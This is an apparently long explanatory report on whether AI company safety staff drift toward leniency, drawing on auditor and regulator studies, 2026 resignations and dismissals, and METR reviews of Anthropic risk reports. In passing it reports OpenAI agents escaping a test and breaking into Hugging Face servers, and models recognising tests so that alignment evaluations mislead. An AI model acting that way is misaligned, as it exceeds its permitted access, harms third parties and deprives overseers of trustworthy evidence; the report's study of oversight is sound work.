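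Veltrop and de Haan propose that earlier work in finance leads supervisors to identify with the sector, and that this identification makes them worse supervisors. The link between sector identification and worse performance was weaker among supervisors who identified more strongly with their own profession. Veltrop and de Haan's figures imply that, among supervisors whose professional identification was one standard deviation below average, a one-standard-deviation increase in sector identification went with a fall of 0.37 standard deviations in rated performance. Among those one standard deviation above average, the fall was only 0.03.

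People who identified more strongly with their profession also tended to identify more strongly with the industry (a correlation of 0.40), so the findings do not show that a professional identity prevents this. Some of the correlation probably reflects people who identify readily with any group they deal with. A supervisor could apparently identify with the banks and still do her job, as long as she also identified as a supervisor.

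In *Supervising Your In-Group?*, Veltrop and colleagues later returned to two Dutch agencies with an experiment and a survey. This time they studied leniency itself, which removes the first study's most serious weakness, its reliance on general ratings of performance. They conclude that identification with the financial sector leads to lenient supervision, and that earlier experience in the sector encourages leniency indirectly, through identification. A strong professional identity again weakened this indirect effect.

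The experiment gives stronger evidence that identifying with the sector causes leniency if the researchers varied how strongly supervisors identified with it, rather than only measuring this and giving everyone a case to judge. If they only measured it, supervisors who identify more might be lenient for some other reason, such as a belief that most banks are honest. Under either design, it is also hard to tell whether a career in banking causes leniency, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to spend five years in a bank.

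### Auditors who identify with a client, and auditors who identify with an employer

Outside auditors often work with the same client for several years, so they have more opportunity than most regulators to grow attached to one organization. *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* (Bamber and Iyer, 2007) found that auditors identify with their clients. Those who identified more were more likely to go along with the client's preferred position, while experienced auditors and those with a strong professional identity were less likely to.

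The finding on experience seems to conflict with the Dutch survey, in which longer-serving supervisors showed slightly more identification. But experience in a profession is different from time spent with one client. An auditor with twenty years' experience has seen many clients, some of whom will have misled her. A safety researcher who has spent her whole career at one AI company has grown closer to it as she gained experience, so the auditors' result may not apply to her.

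Safety staff are employees of the organization they check, which makes internal auditors a closer comparison than external ones. Stefaniak, Houston and Cornell compared the two kinds of auditor in *The Effects of Employer and Client Identification on Internal and External Auditors' Evaluations of Internal Control Deficiencies* (2012). The internal auditors identified more with the company than the external auditors did, but they were less lenient in judging weaknesses in its internal controls, the procedures it uses to prevent errors and fraud.

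The comparison between the two groups undermines the rule that more identification means more leniency. It can't by itself show that identification made the insiders stricter, because the groups also differ in training, pay and what happens to them if they miss something. An employee who cares about her company has good reason to want its faults found, while an outside auditor may agree with the client mainly to keep the relationship pleasant.

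Managers' motives may also matter. Commerford, Mullis and Stefaniak (2023) compared external auditors, in-house internal auditors and outsourced internal auditors while varying management's motives for its reporting. The external auditors were more lenient in some conditions than in others. A checker loyal to the organization could well resist a manager who hides a problem for the sake of his bonus but sympathise with one who hides it to save the company.

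This distinction limits how much the stricter insiders should reassure AI companies. Weak financial controls threaten the company itself, so an employee can protect her employer and do her job at the same time. A safety researcher who finds that outsiders could steal the company's model is in a similar position. But the research on financial controls provides little reassurance about a release that would earn the company money while most of the possible harm fell on strangers, because loyalty to the company could then make her more lenient.

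Internal auditors also advise on the systems they evaluate. Burt's dissertation on their double identity describes how they must act as a "trusted insider" for the company while meeting the standards of their profession. The Institute of Internal Auditors believes the inside role helps them understand the controls and find weaknesses. *The impact of audit reforms on objectivity* warns, however, that internal auditors lack objectivity when they act as consultants, and that external auditors may rely on them too much if this also affects the internal auditors' checking. Safety staff who help build a safeguard and later judge whether it is strong enough face the same difficulty.

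Some closeness between overseers and the people they oversee may still be useful. University of Groningen's *The psychology of regulation* (2017) draws on social identity theory to argue that the distance between supervisors and managers affects how well supervisors can guide managers' behavior. Developers may take an objection more seriously from someone they consider part of their group. If a company distanced its safety team from developers to protect the team's independence, the developers could stop listening to the team.

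### From a difference between people to a change in one person

The Dutch survey questioned each supervisor only once, so it cannot show whether an individual's beliefs drifted over time. Its most relevant result is that supervisors who had worked at the agency longer identified slightly more with the financial sector. In the regression, each additional 5.7 years was associated with identification about 0.14 of a point higher on the seven-point scale, a statistically significant difference. Veltrop and de Haan nevertheless say in their discussion that time at the agency had no effect on identification, and they use this to question whether moving supervisors around would help.

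That association could be drift, but it could just as easily arise because people who identify less with the sector leave sooner. Suppose half of an agency's recruits score 2.5 on identification with the sector, half score 3.5, and nobody ever changes. The average starts at 3.0. If low scorers leave sooner, so that after six years high scorers outnumber them two to one, the average among those who remain is 3.17, a slightly larger rise than the one in the survey. The agency may also have hired a different kind of person in earlier years.

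To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to question the same supervisors soon after they start and again several years later, and keep track of those who leave. A rising score would show that supervisors had grown more attached to the sector, but not whether they had become wrong about it. To test for that, researchers would also need to give them the same ambiguous cases each time and compare their answers with those of capable people outside the agency.

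Identification may also accompany leniency without causing it. Long contact with an industry gives a supervisor friends there, knowledge of its problems and perhaps hopes of a job. Any of these could make her both more lenient and more likely to say "we" when she talks about the industry. Veltrop and de Haan tried to isolate the effect of identification by using supervisors' earlier years in finance as a source of variation in it. This works only if those years affect performance through identification alone, which is hard to believe, since they also teach people how banks work. Bias can also occur without identification. In the laboratory experiments with hired judges, people favored clients they had never met.

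Experiments that bring a professional identity to mind offer a cleaner test. *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, a thesis on auditors' judgments, argues that even a strong professional identity helps only if the auditor is thinking of herself as a professional while making the judgment. One laboratory experiment supports this. Internal auditors who identified strongly with their employer judged control weaknesses to be more severe when they had their profession more in mind. So identity can affect a judgment within a single session, but the experiment doesn't show that the effect would last through years in the same office.

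The equivalent profession for safety staff is also unclear. In the Dutch questionnaire, people reported whether they felt solidarity with supervisors in general, a group that extends beyond any one agency and has no stake in any one bank. A safety researcher might feel the same solidarity with safety researchers at other companies and at universities. But if she thinks of her profession as her own company's safety team, a stronger professional identity could tie her more closely to the company.

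## Do safety departures from AI companies show changed minds or a changed workforce?

A departure from an AI company shows at most what one person believed when they left. It can also shift a safety team's average belief by changing who remains, even if nobody changes their mind. The public record includes many resignations but few of the numbers needed to distinguish this effect from belief drift.

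### How an average can fall when nobody changes their mind

*The People Make the Place* (1987), by the organizational psychologist Benjamin Schneider, gives the standard account of how an organization's staff come to resemble one another over the years. People apply to organizations whose goals appeal to them (attraction), the organization chooses applicants who seem to fit (selection), and people who turn out not to fit tend to leave sooner (attrition). Schneider thought that the kind of people who come and stay mostly determine what the organization is like, although a visitor might conclude that the organization had moulded them. He also warned that an organization full of similar people may fail to notice when its situation has changed.

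Schneider and colleagues tested part of this in 1998 with personality data on about 13,000 managers from 142 American organizations. Managers in the same organization had more similar personalities than expected by chance. But the data came from a single point in time, so they could not show which of the three processes was responsible, and personality is not the same as a belief about risk.

Suppose a company has 100 safety staff. Half put the chance of some disaster at 30%, and half put it at 10%. In one year, 20 of the more worried group and 5 of the less worried group leave, and all 25 replacements put the chance at 10%.

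| | Staff at 30% | Staff at 10% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 20% |
| After 25 people leave | 30 | 45 | 18% |
| After 25 replacements arrive | 30 | 70 | 16% |

Half of the fall comes from who left and half from who arrived. If the replacements had split evenly between the two views, as the original staff did, the mean would have ended at 18.5%. If each group's departure rate stayed the same from year to year and the company kept hiring people at 10%, the mean would be 13.6% after the second year and about 12.2% after the third.

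The fall is only four points, but the team has gone from an even split to 70 to 30, with the worried side in the minority. If the larger side usually wins disagreements, the worried side used to have a fair chance of winning and now mostly loses.

A comparison of the yearly averages would make this look like belief drift, although none of the 75 people who stayed changed their mind.

Selection could also act on beliefs other than the size of the risk. If two people both put the risk at 30%, the one who thinks a particular company makes it worse probably won't apply there, but the one who thinks the company reduces it by being more careful than its rivals might. A company could then fill up with very worried people who nearly all agree that it should stay at the front of the field. A survey of their risk estimates would look reassuring, but it wouldn't measure that agreement.

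### The OpenAI departures of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. In May OpenAI lost both leaders of its Superalignment team, which studied how to control systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, left without criticizing the company publicly. Jan Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do and would do it. OpenAI broke up the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

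Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for advanced AI. He left in October 2024, partly because he found it hard to be impartial about an organization while working with its people every day. Safety staff who leave rarely cite a risk to their own independence of mind.

### The departures of 2026

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and the risks they pose. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. That July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Benton also thought Anthropic had avoided an incident that severe partly by luck.

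Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted his post, in which he accused both Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. At Anthropic, he wrote, people understood the stakes but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

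His complaint was narrower than some headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reported that he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that it would have to cut corners later.

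Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he agreed with Coxon about the danger. He added that he believed the company was trying its best, though it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

OpenAI dismissed three safety staff around the end of September. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had both worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI said the three had violated its policies by mishandling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons.

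The three dispute this. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered the allegations they knew of:

- Korbak had tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during the investigation. He said separately that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.
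- Balesni had discussed joint safety commitments with people at other companies. The letter says that board members and senior executives knew of this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

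All three also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The company replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Without published evidence from the investigation, outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

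David Robinson's departure from OpenAI became public on 3 October. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, and in an essay in *The Atlantic* he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He objected to OpenAI's basic method of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. OpenAI said it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. Press reports did not suggest a link between his resignation and the dismissals.

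### What a protest shows about the people who stay

Robinson's case is the best evidence in this group that a checker can resist drift for years. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where launches depended in part on documents he oversaw. If working closely with developers always led checkers to adopt their views, he would have adopted them too. But his standards may have slipped for a time and then recovered. He could have written the same essay whether he had objected to every launch or had accepted eleven and objected to the twelfth.

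Coxon's case is weaker evidence. He had spent only four months at Anthropic, little time for gradual change, and he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He judged his employers as a developer, so his case doesn't show a checker keeping his independence. He did give up Anthropic shares for his opinion, two months before they would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

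The dismissed researchers may be an exception to the link between identifying with a company and being lenient toward it. They wrote in their letter that OpenAI was "much more than a job", that its mission had been central to their lives, and that they were "immensely proud" of the team. If they meant this, they identified strongly with the company while pressing it on safety. Similarly, the internal auditors identified more with their company than outside auditors did, yet were stricter. But the researchers were asking the company's directors to listen, which gave them a reason to sound loyal.

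We can learn little from these cases about the staff who remained. For example, two companies might each start with 50 worried people on their safety staff. At one, nobody's views drift, and five people resign in protest. At the other, 30 gradually come to share management's view, and five of the remaining 20 resign in protest. Outsiders would see five protest resignations at each company. To tell the companies apart, they would need surveys or other evidence of what the 45 who stayed think.

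An absence of protest is just as ambiguous. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that Anthropic had largely avoided public resignations of this kind. Its staff may have had less to protest about. Their views may also have drifted, or they may have kept quiet about their concerns or decided that staying was the best way to reduce the risk.

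A resignation certainly leaves the team with one fewer dissenter. Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s suggest why a single dissenter can matter. Participants compared the lengths of lines after hearing the rest of the group agree on a wrong answer. They went along with the majority only about a quarter as often when one other person answered truthfully. Their errors rose again if that person left partway through, but rose more if that person stayed and joined the majority.

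Judging lines among strangers is very different from arguing about a release with colleagues. But if the pattern carries over, a colleague who resigns does less damage to the remaining dissenters than one who stays and gradually changes their mind, because the one who resigned has at least shown them that someone else saw the same problem.

Benton's move also shows that a dissenter who leaves a company can keep checking it. Anthropic's safety team lost a worried member to an outside evaluator, which gained someone who knows how the company works.

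### A change of mind that appeared only after leaving

Shaya Zarkesh gives the most direct testimony about belief. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, did research on training models to use computers, and rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team, so his job was not to check the company either. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh 2026), published about three months after he left, he writes that he did not fully see the extent of his "own motivated reasoning" until he had gone.

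Zarkesh's explanation closely fits the research on motivated reasoning. Anthropic justifies building frontier models partly by arguing that its rivals would be less careful. Employees who come to think better of those rivals therefore have to think worse of their own work, which is painful if they took the job out of altruism. Zarkesh believes this gives both the company and its staff a reason to keep a low opinion of competitors. Coxon noticed something similar after only four months and told Axios there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

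If Zarkesh is right, the belief that drifts most easily may be about how rivals would behave. A safety researcher could keep her estimate of the danger at 30% for years and still approve more and more of what her company proposes, because she has become surer that a rival would do worse. Neither her risk estimate nor her test results would show this change.

His account is not proof. He already had doubts when he left, and he then had hundreds of conversations with journalists, people in AI safety and employees of other companies. He may have learned from them that he had been biased, but he may also have started to adopt their outlook, since people can identify with groups outside their company too. He is also recalling his past reasoning after reaching a conclusion that makes it look bad.

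Exit interviews and farewell letters can miss belief drift, because people whose views have drifted may not realize it until months after they leave, if at all. People who never leave don't have that later realization.

### The departures that nobody counts

Most people who leave a job do so for money, family, boredom or a better project, and don't publish a letter about it. Their departures change a team's average belief as much as protest resignations do. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led work on alignment, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 because he wanted to concentrate on that research. He said explicitly that he was not leaving over a lack of support for it. A list of protest resignations would therefore omit him, even though OpenAI lost an alignment researcher.

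Moves between rival companies also make the overall trend hard to interpret. When a researcher who puts the risk at 30% leaves one company for another, the average estimate falls at the first and probably rises at the second, while the industry's average stays the same. Leike and Schulman both went from OpenAI to Anthropic. If many worried people made the same move, the views of the two companies' safety staff could grow further apart without anyone changing their mind.

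No AI company publishes yearly counts of the safety staff who join and leave, with their reasons. Kokotajlo told *Fortune* in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of human-level AI and that about 16 remained. He thought people had given up individually. His estimate covers only one group, which he had already left, and it does not show how worried the leavers were compared with those who stayed or with the people OpenAI hired later.

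Until May 2024, employees' silence on leaving OpenAI was hard to interpret because the company asked them to sign an agreement not to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, so some people who seemed to leave contentedly may have kept quiet because they had signed. Kokotajlo refused. After press reports, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released most former employees from the agreement.

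Hiring can change a team's average estimate just as departures can. If a team of 100 with a mean estimate of 20% hires another 100 people whose estimate is 10%, the mean drops to 15% even if nobody leaves. After three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". This suggests most of OpenAI's staff arrived recently, through growth, turnover or both, so recruitment could have changed the company's average outlook a great deal.

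Anthropic may be different. Zarkesh says that few people leave it, and if that is true of its safety staff, attrition cannot explain much of any shift in their views, though hiring and transfers still could. He credits the company with moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers, who make models more powerful, into safety work. These transfers may also change the average belief of the safety staff, but outsiders cannot tell in which direction. Low turnover also gives drift more time to happen, because it keeps the same people in the same surroundings for longer.

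As with the Dutch supervisors, distinguishing turnover from changed minds would require questioning the same people repeatedly. A company would also have to record every entry and exit, including transfers and moves to rivals.

### Staying without speaking

Dissenters who stay can also go unnoticed. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken asked why employees in so many organizations know about serious problems but don't tell their superiors. They traced this partly to managers who dislike negative feedback and who assume that they know best or that agreement is a sign of health. Such managers keep decisions to themselves and give employees few ways to raise objections. Employees compare notes and come to share a belief that speaking up is useless or dangerous. New recruits can pick up that belief from colleagues without ever having tried to speak up themselves.

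Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin then interviewed 40 employees from several industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Of these, 85% recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. They also feared damaging relationships or being punished, and doubted that speaking up would change anything. Forty interviews are too few to establish how common silence is, and the 85% includes people who recalled only one occasion in their career. But anyone who has been the only person in a meeting to oppose a launch would recognize the reasons.

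Safety staff who still disagree but have stopped objecting look the same from outside as staff who have changed their minds. In the earlier example, a director reading the minutes would see that the safety researcher objected twice in 2023 and not at all in 2026, but would not know why. An anonymous survey could distinguish the two cases if the researcher trusted it to be anonymous.

Silence also misleads colleagues. If five people on a team of ten have doubts but keep quiet, each of them sees nine colleagues who seem content. Each may conclude that they are the only one with doubts and look for the mistake in their own reasoning. Self-silencing could therefore lead to real drift, even though the first person to keep quiet had not changed her mind.

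Korbak and colleagues say that something like this has begun at OpenAI. They claim in their letter that communications about their dismissal have made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. Wang wrote on social media that she thought the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

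They are not neutral witnesses, since they were defending their own conduct, and a claim about other people's fear is hard to check. But the effect they describe does not depend on who is right about the dismissals. Even if OpenAI had good grounds that it cannot disclose, its remaining staff would know that three colleagues who dealt with outside evaluators abruptly lost their jobs, and they would have to guess what contact was allowed. A cautious employee would avoid anything that might be forbidden. Clear rules on contact with outsiders, which the letter asks for, would reduce the guessing whether or not the dismissals were justified. Protection against dismissal is a separate issue, because it concerns who holds power over the people doing the checking.

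There is also evidence that some staff have spoken up. The letter mentions a petition to slow frontier development that 394 OpenAI employees signed, and Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon under his own name. Both came before the dismissals, so neither shows whether staff have spoken up less since. Signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is also much safer than objecting alone to one release, and a safety check usually needs someone to object alone.

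Senior staff may also be more worried than they say publicly. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press and express fear in private. If so, outsiders who judge drift by their interviews will overestimate it.

### Should worried staff leave?

On 8 October, a week after the dismissals became public, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, called on researchers who put safety first to quit frontier AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argued that safety work there is not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He asked staff to consider whether they wanted to be part of the effort at all.

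Bengio described his own motivated reasoning. For years, he wrote, he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time. He stopped when the release of ChatGPT showed him that the field was much further along than he had assumed. He spent those years mainly as a university professor, which shows that people can reason this way without working for a company.

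He conceded that there are "real reasons to continue" working inside the companies, above all better access to information and resources. He also has a stake in whether staff stay, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safe AI by other means. His letter says that efforts like his lack time and "people like you".

The main reply is that less worried people will carry on the work. A 2024 post by Remmelt Ellen, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, had provoked this argument well before Bengio's letter. It argued that long hours among well-paid colleagues impair a researcher's judgment about safety, and that a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealists and reassure the public. A commenter answered that whoever took the vacant job would on average be less skilled and less motivated toward safety. The commenter also argued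 that beliefs within an organization tend to converge, so one with persuasive worriers will end up more worried than one without them. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, also disagreed with Ellen, saying that a job at one of these companies could be the best step for some of its readers.

Schneider's model gives the reply some support. In the team of 100, if all 50 worried members followed Bengio's advice and the company replaced them with people who think 10%, the mean would fall from 20% to 10%, and nobody would remain to argue for the higher figure. Benton describes people at AI companies who feel caught between leaving the work to "less conscientious people" and possibly taking part in enormous harm by continuing.

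The reply holds only if the company can find replacements. Expert testers are scarce, so if many left at once, their posts could stay empty for months. That might delay releases, as Bengio would hope, or the company might release models after weaker tests. Ellen also objected to treating the matter as one person's choice. A single resignation may change only who does the job, whereas an open refusal by a whole community could alert the public and make it harder for the company to hire. Nobody has tried that, so we can only guess at its effect.

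Belief drift also weakens the reply. A worried researcher is more useful than her replacement only while her judgment differs from his. If her risk estimate is 30% when she joins and drifts to 10% over four years without good evidence, the company gets the same opinion the replacement would have given, with the added credibility of someone known for her concern. If she stays worried but keeps quiet, the result is nearly the same, except that she might still speak up when something bad enough happens.

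A safety researcher who stays because someone worse would take her job is badly placed to notice whether her own views have drifted. She can give that reason however far the company's standards fall, as long as one less careful candidate exists, and it always supports staying, which lets her keep her salary, colleagues and projects. The reason may still be correct. A researcher who relies on it could write down, before the next round of tests, which results would make her object and which would make her leave, and give the note to someone outside the company.

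## Do safety staff inside AI companies judge risk differently from outsiders?

Little published research directly compares how safety staff inside AI companies and outsiders judge risk. The closest evidence comes from a handful of cases in which Anthropic assessed the risk from its own models and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, then reviewed the assessment. METR mostly agreed with Anthropic about the size of the risk but found the supporting argument less convincing than Anthropic did. Belief drift could explain that gap, but so could several more benign differences between the two organizations.

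### Two readings of one risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report covering February to July. A blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The rating refers to the risk that a model with aims its developers did not intend does serious harm.

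In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that testers have missed. It calls severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive "very unlikely" on four grounds: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the particular training these models received, and its tests of how they behave. Each ground alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

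Three METR researchers reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

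If a model is safe only because it cannot do much damage, a more capable successor may not be safe, whereas safety that comes from good training might carry over. Two parties who give a model the same low risk rating today for different reasons could therefore disagree about a release six months later.

An earlier dispute suggests how two careful readers could disagree about the strength of such a case. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR disagreed with the company mainly about how sensitive its alignment tests were, given that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognizes the test could make several kinds of evidence misleading at once.

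Suppose two readers both start by putting the chance of hidden misalignment at 20%, then see three test results that are each three times as likely if the model is fine as if it is misaligned. The first reader treats the results as independent and applies that factor of three for each one, so her estimate falls to about 1%. The second thinks a single flaw could have produced all three results, so he counts them as one and his estimate falls only to about 8%. Neither has to be biased, but someone who hopes the model is fine will find it easier to treat the results as independent.

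METR also reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risk that automated research and development (R&D), in which AI systems do research themselves, could lead to a catastrophe. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence persuaded it to agree. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the new rating but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

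| METR's review | Anthropic's rating of the risk | METR on the rating | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, automated R&D | Very low | Agreed after seeing later evidence | The report did not adequately support the rating |
| October 2026, misalignment | Low | Agreed as a best guess | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| November 2026, automated R&D | Low | Agreed | The models may already have crossed the early warning threshold |

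If Anthropic's staff had drifted far and METR's had not, we might expect at least one of these ratings to differ. A smaller drift could still show up in the last column, because motivated reasoning often means accepting weaker evidence for a welcome conclusion.

### Information, standards and roles

METR's change of mind in May shows how much a difference in information can affect judgments of risk. Its evaluators went from probably disagreeing with Anthropic to agreeing with it, without changing employer. If someone had compared the two organizations a little earlier, the difference in their judgments would have looked like bias at Anthropic.

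Jurkovic and colleagues had less information for the October review. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". But that version included examples missing from the public one, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So private information doesn't always reassure people, and an outsider who read only the public version might have been less worried than METR.

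The two organizations may also apply different standards. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models safer or just better at the benchmarks. Without an agreed method, each reader decides what evidence is adequate. Anthropic has to decide whether to keep using a model and may settle for the most likely answer, while a reviewer can ask how bad things would be if that answer were wrong.

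Their roles also differ, since Anthropic's staff wrote an argument for a conclusion and METR's staff looked for flaws in it. People who traded those roles might well adopt each other's opinions, as the experiments with plaintiffs and defendants suggest.

A fairer comparison would match an outside reviewer with an inside one, and Anthropic came close to arranging this in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned actions by that summer's models was very low but not fully negligible. Two employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed the report internally. METR reviewed it externally and agreed with the conclusion. But Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of the internal review, so any similarity between the two reviews could come from METR having read it. A clean comparison would require each side to write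 down its judgment before seeing the other's.

METR isn't a neutral baseline either. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a METR disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Comparing METR with Anthropic will understate any drift if METR shares some of the companies' outlook, and overstate it if METR attracts people who were unusually worried to begin with.

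Nobody else can easily repeat the comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. It also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. Motivated reasoning can most easily affect judgments about evidence this ambiguous, but unbiased people also disagree about such evidence. All these cases come from the same two organizations, so they provide no evidence about OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

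### Alarm inside the companies

Many insiders are worried about the risks. Mills (2026) reported in Axios in November, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, and others want training to stop. In August, a source had told Axios of "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

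The concerns that employees shared with a journalist count against a simple version of drift, in which everyone at an AI company gradually becomes comfortable with its products. They count for less against a weaker version, because people who talk to a journalist about danger are probably more worried than their colleagues, and "many employees" could be a small share of two large workforces. These employees also may not be safety staff.

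Safety staff inside AI companies have seen models that the public hasn't. Suppose the evidence on an unreleased model would lead an unbiased person to put the chance of a disaster at 40%, while outsiders who know nothing about the model say 20%. An insider who says 30% is more worried than the outsiders but has still drifted ten percentage points below what the evidence supports.

Hubinger's job includes checking Anthropic, as its head of alignment science and one of the two inside reviewers of the 2025 sabotage report. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that, in his reply to Jacob Coxon's resignation post, he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He considered the risk from existing models low.

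Hubinger's estimate is high even compared with those of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Hubinger's figure is at least as high and covers only ten years, while most versions of the survey question set no such limit. But the survey dates from 2023, and its respondents might give higher figures today.

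His colleague Samuel Marks told Fortune (2026) that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If drift grew with time at a company, we might expect the reverse. But this is one person's impression, and seniority isn't the same as length of service. Anthropic's founders started the company partly because they were worried about AI, so its senior people may have been more worried from the start. They also see more confidential evidence than junior staff.

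Someone who worries about the long run may still not be a strict checker, though. Hubinger's post contains separate judgments about the next decade and today's models. A frightening ten-year forecast doesn't delay any particular launch and does little harm to a researcher's standing at a company founded on concern about AI, but a high risk estimate for the current model can delay a product that colleagues have worked on for months. Motivated reasoning should therefore affect estimates for current models much more, and a researcher could keep the frightening forecast while approving one release after another. Nothing public suggests that Hubinger has done this, and METR also rated the risk from the summer's models as low.

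Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to any numerical estimate of existential risk from AI. He points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one, yet people hear a figure from Anthropic's alignment lead as an expert estimate. His objection also applies to using these figures to detect drift. If Hubinger's estimate fell to 5% next year, we would have no record of past successes by which to judge whether the new figure was better than the old one.

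### The charge of drift from within the field

Some AI safety researchers have accused their colleagues of something close to belief drift. In arguments on their forums in August 2026, they said that money, status and influence pull people toward the companies, and that what people want affects what they believe. On this view, a researcher who takes a well-paid job invents excuses for it, but her unspoken sense of what is dangerous also changes, and high intelligence only helps her produce better justifications.

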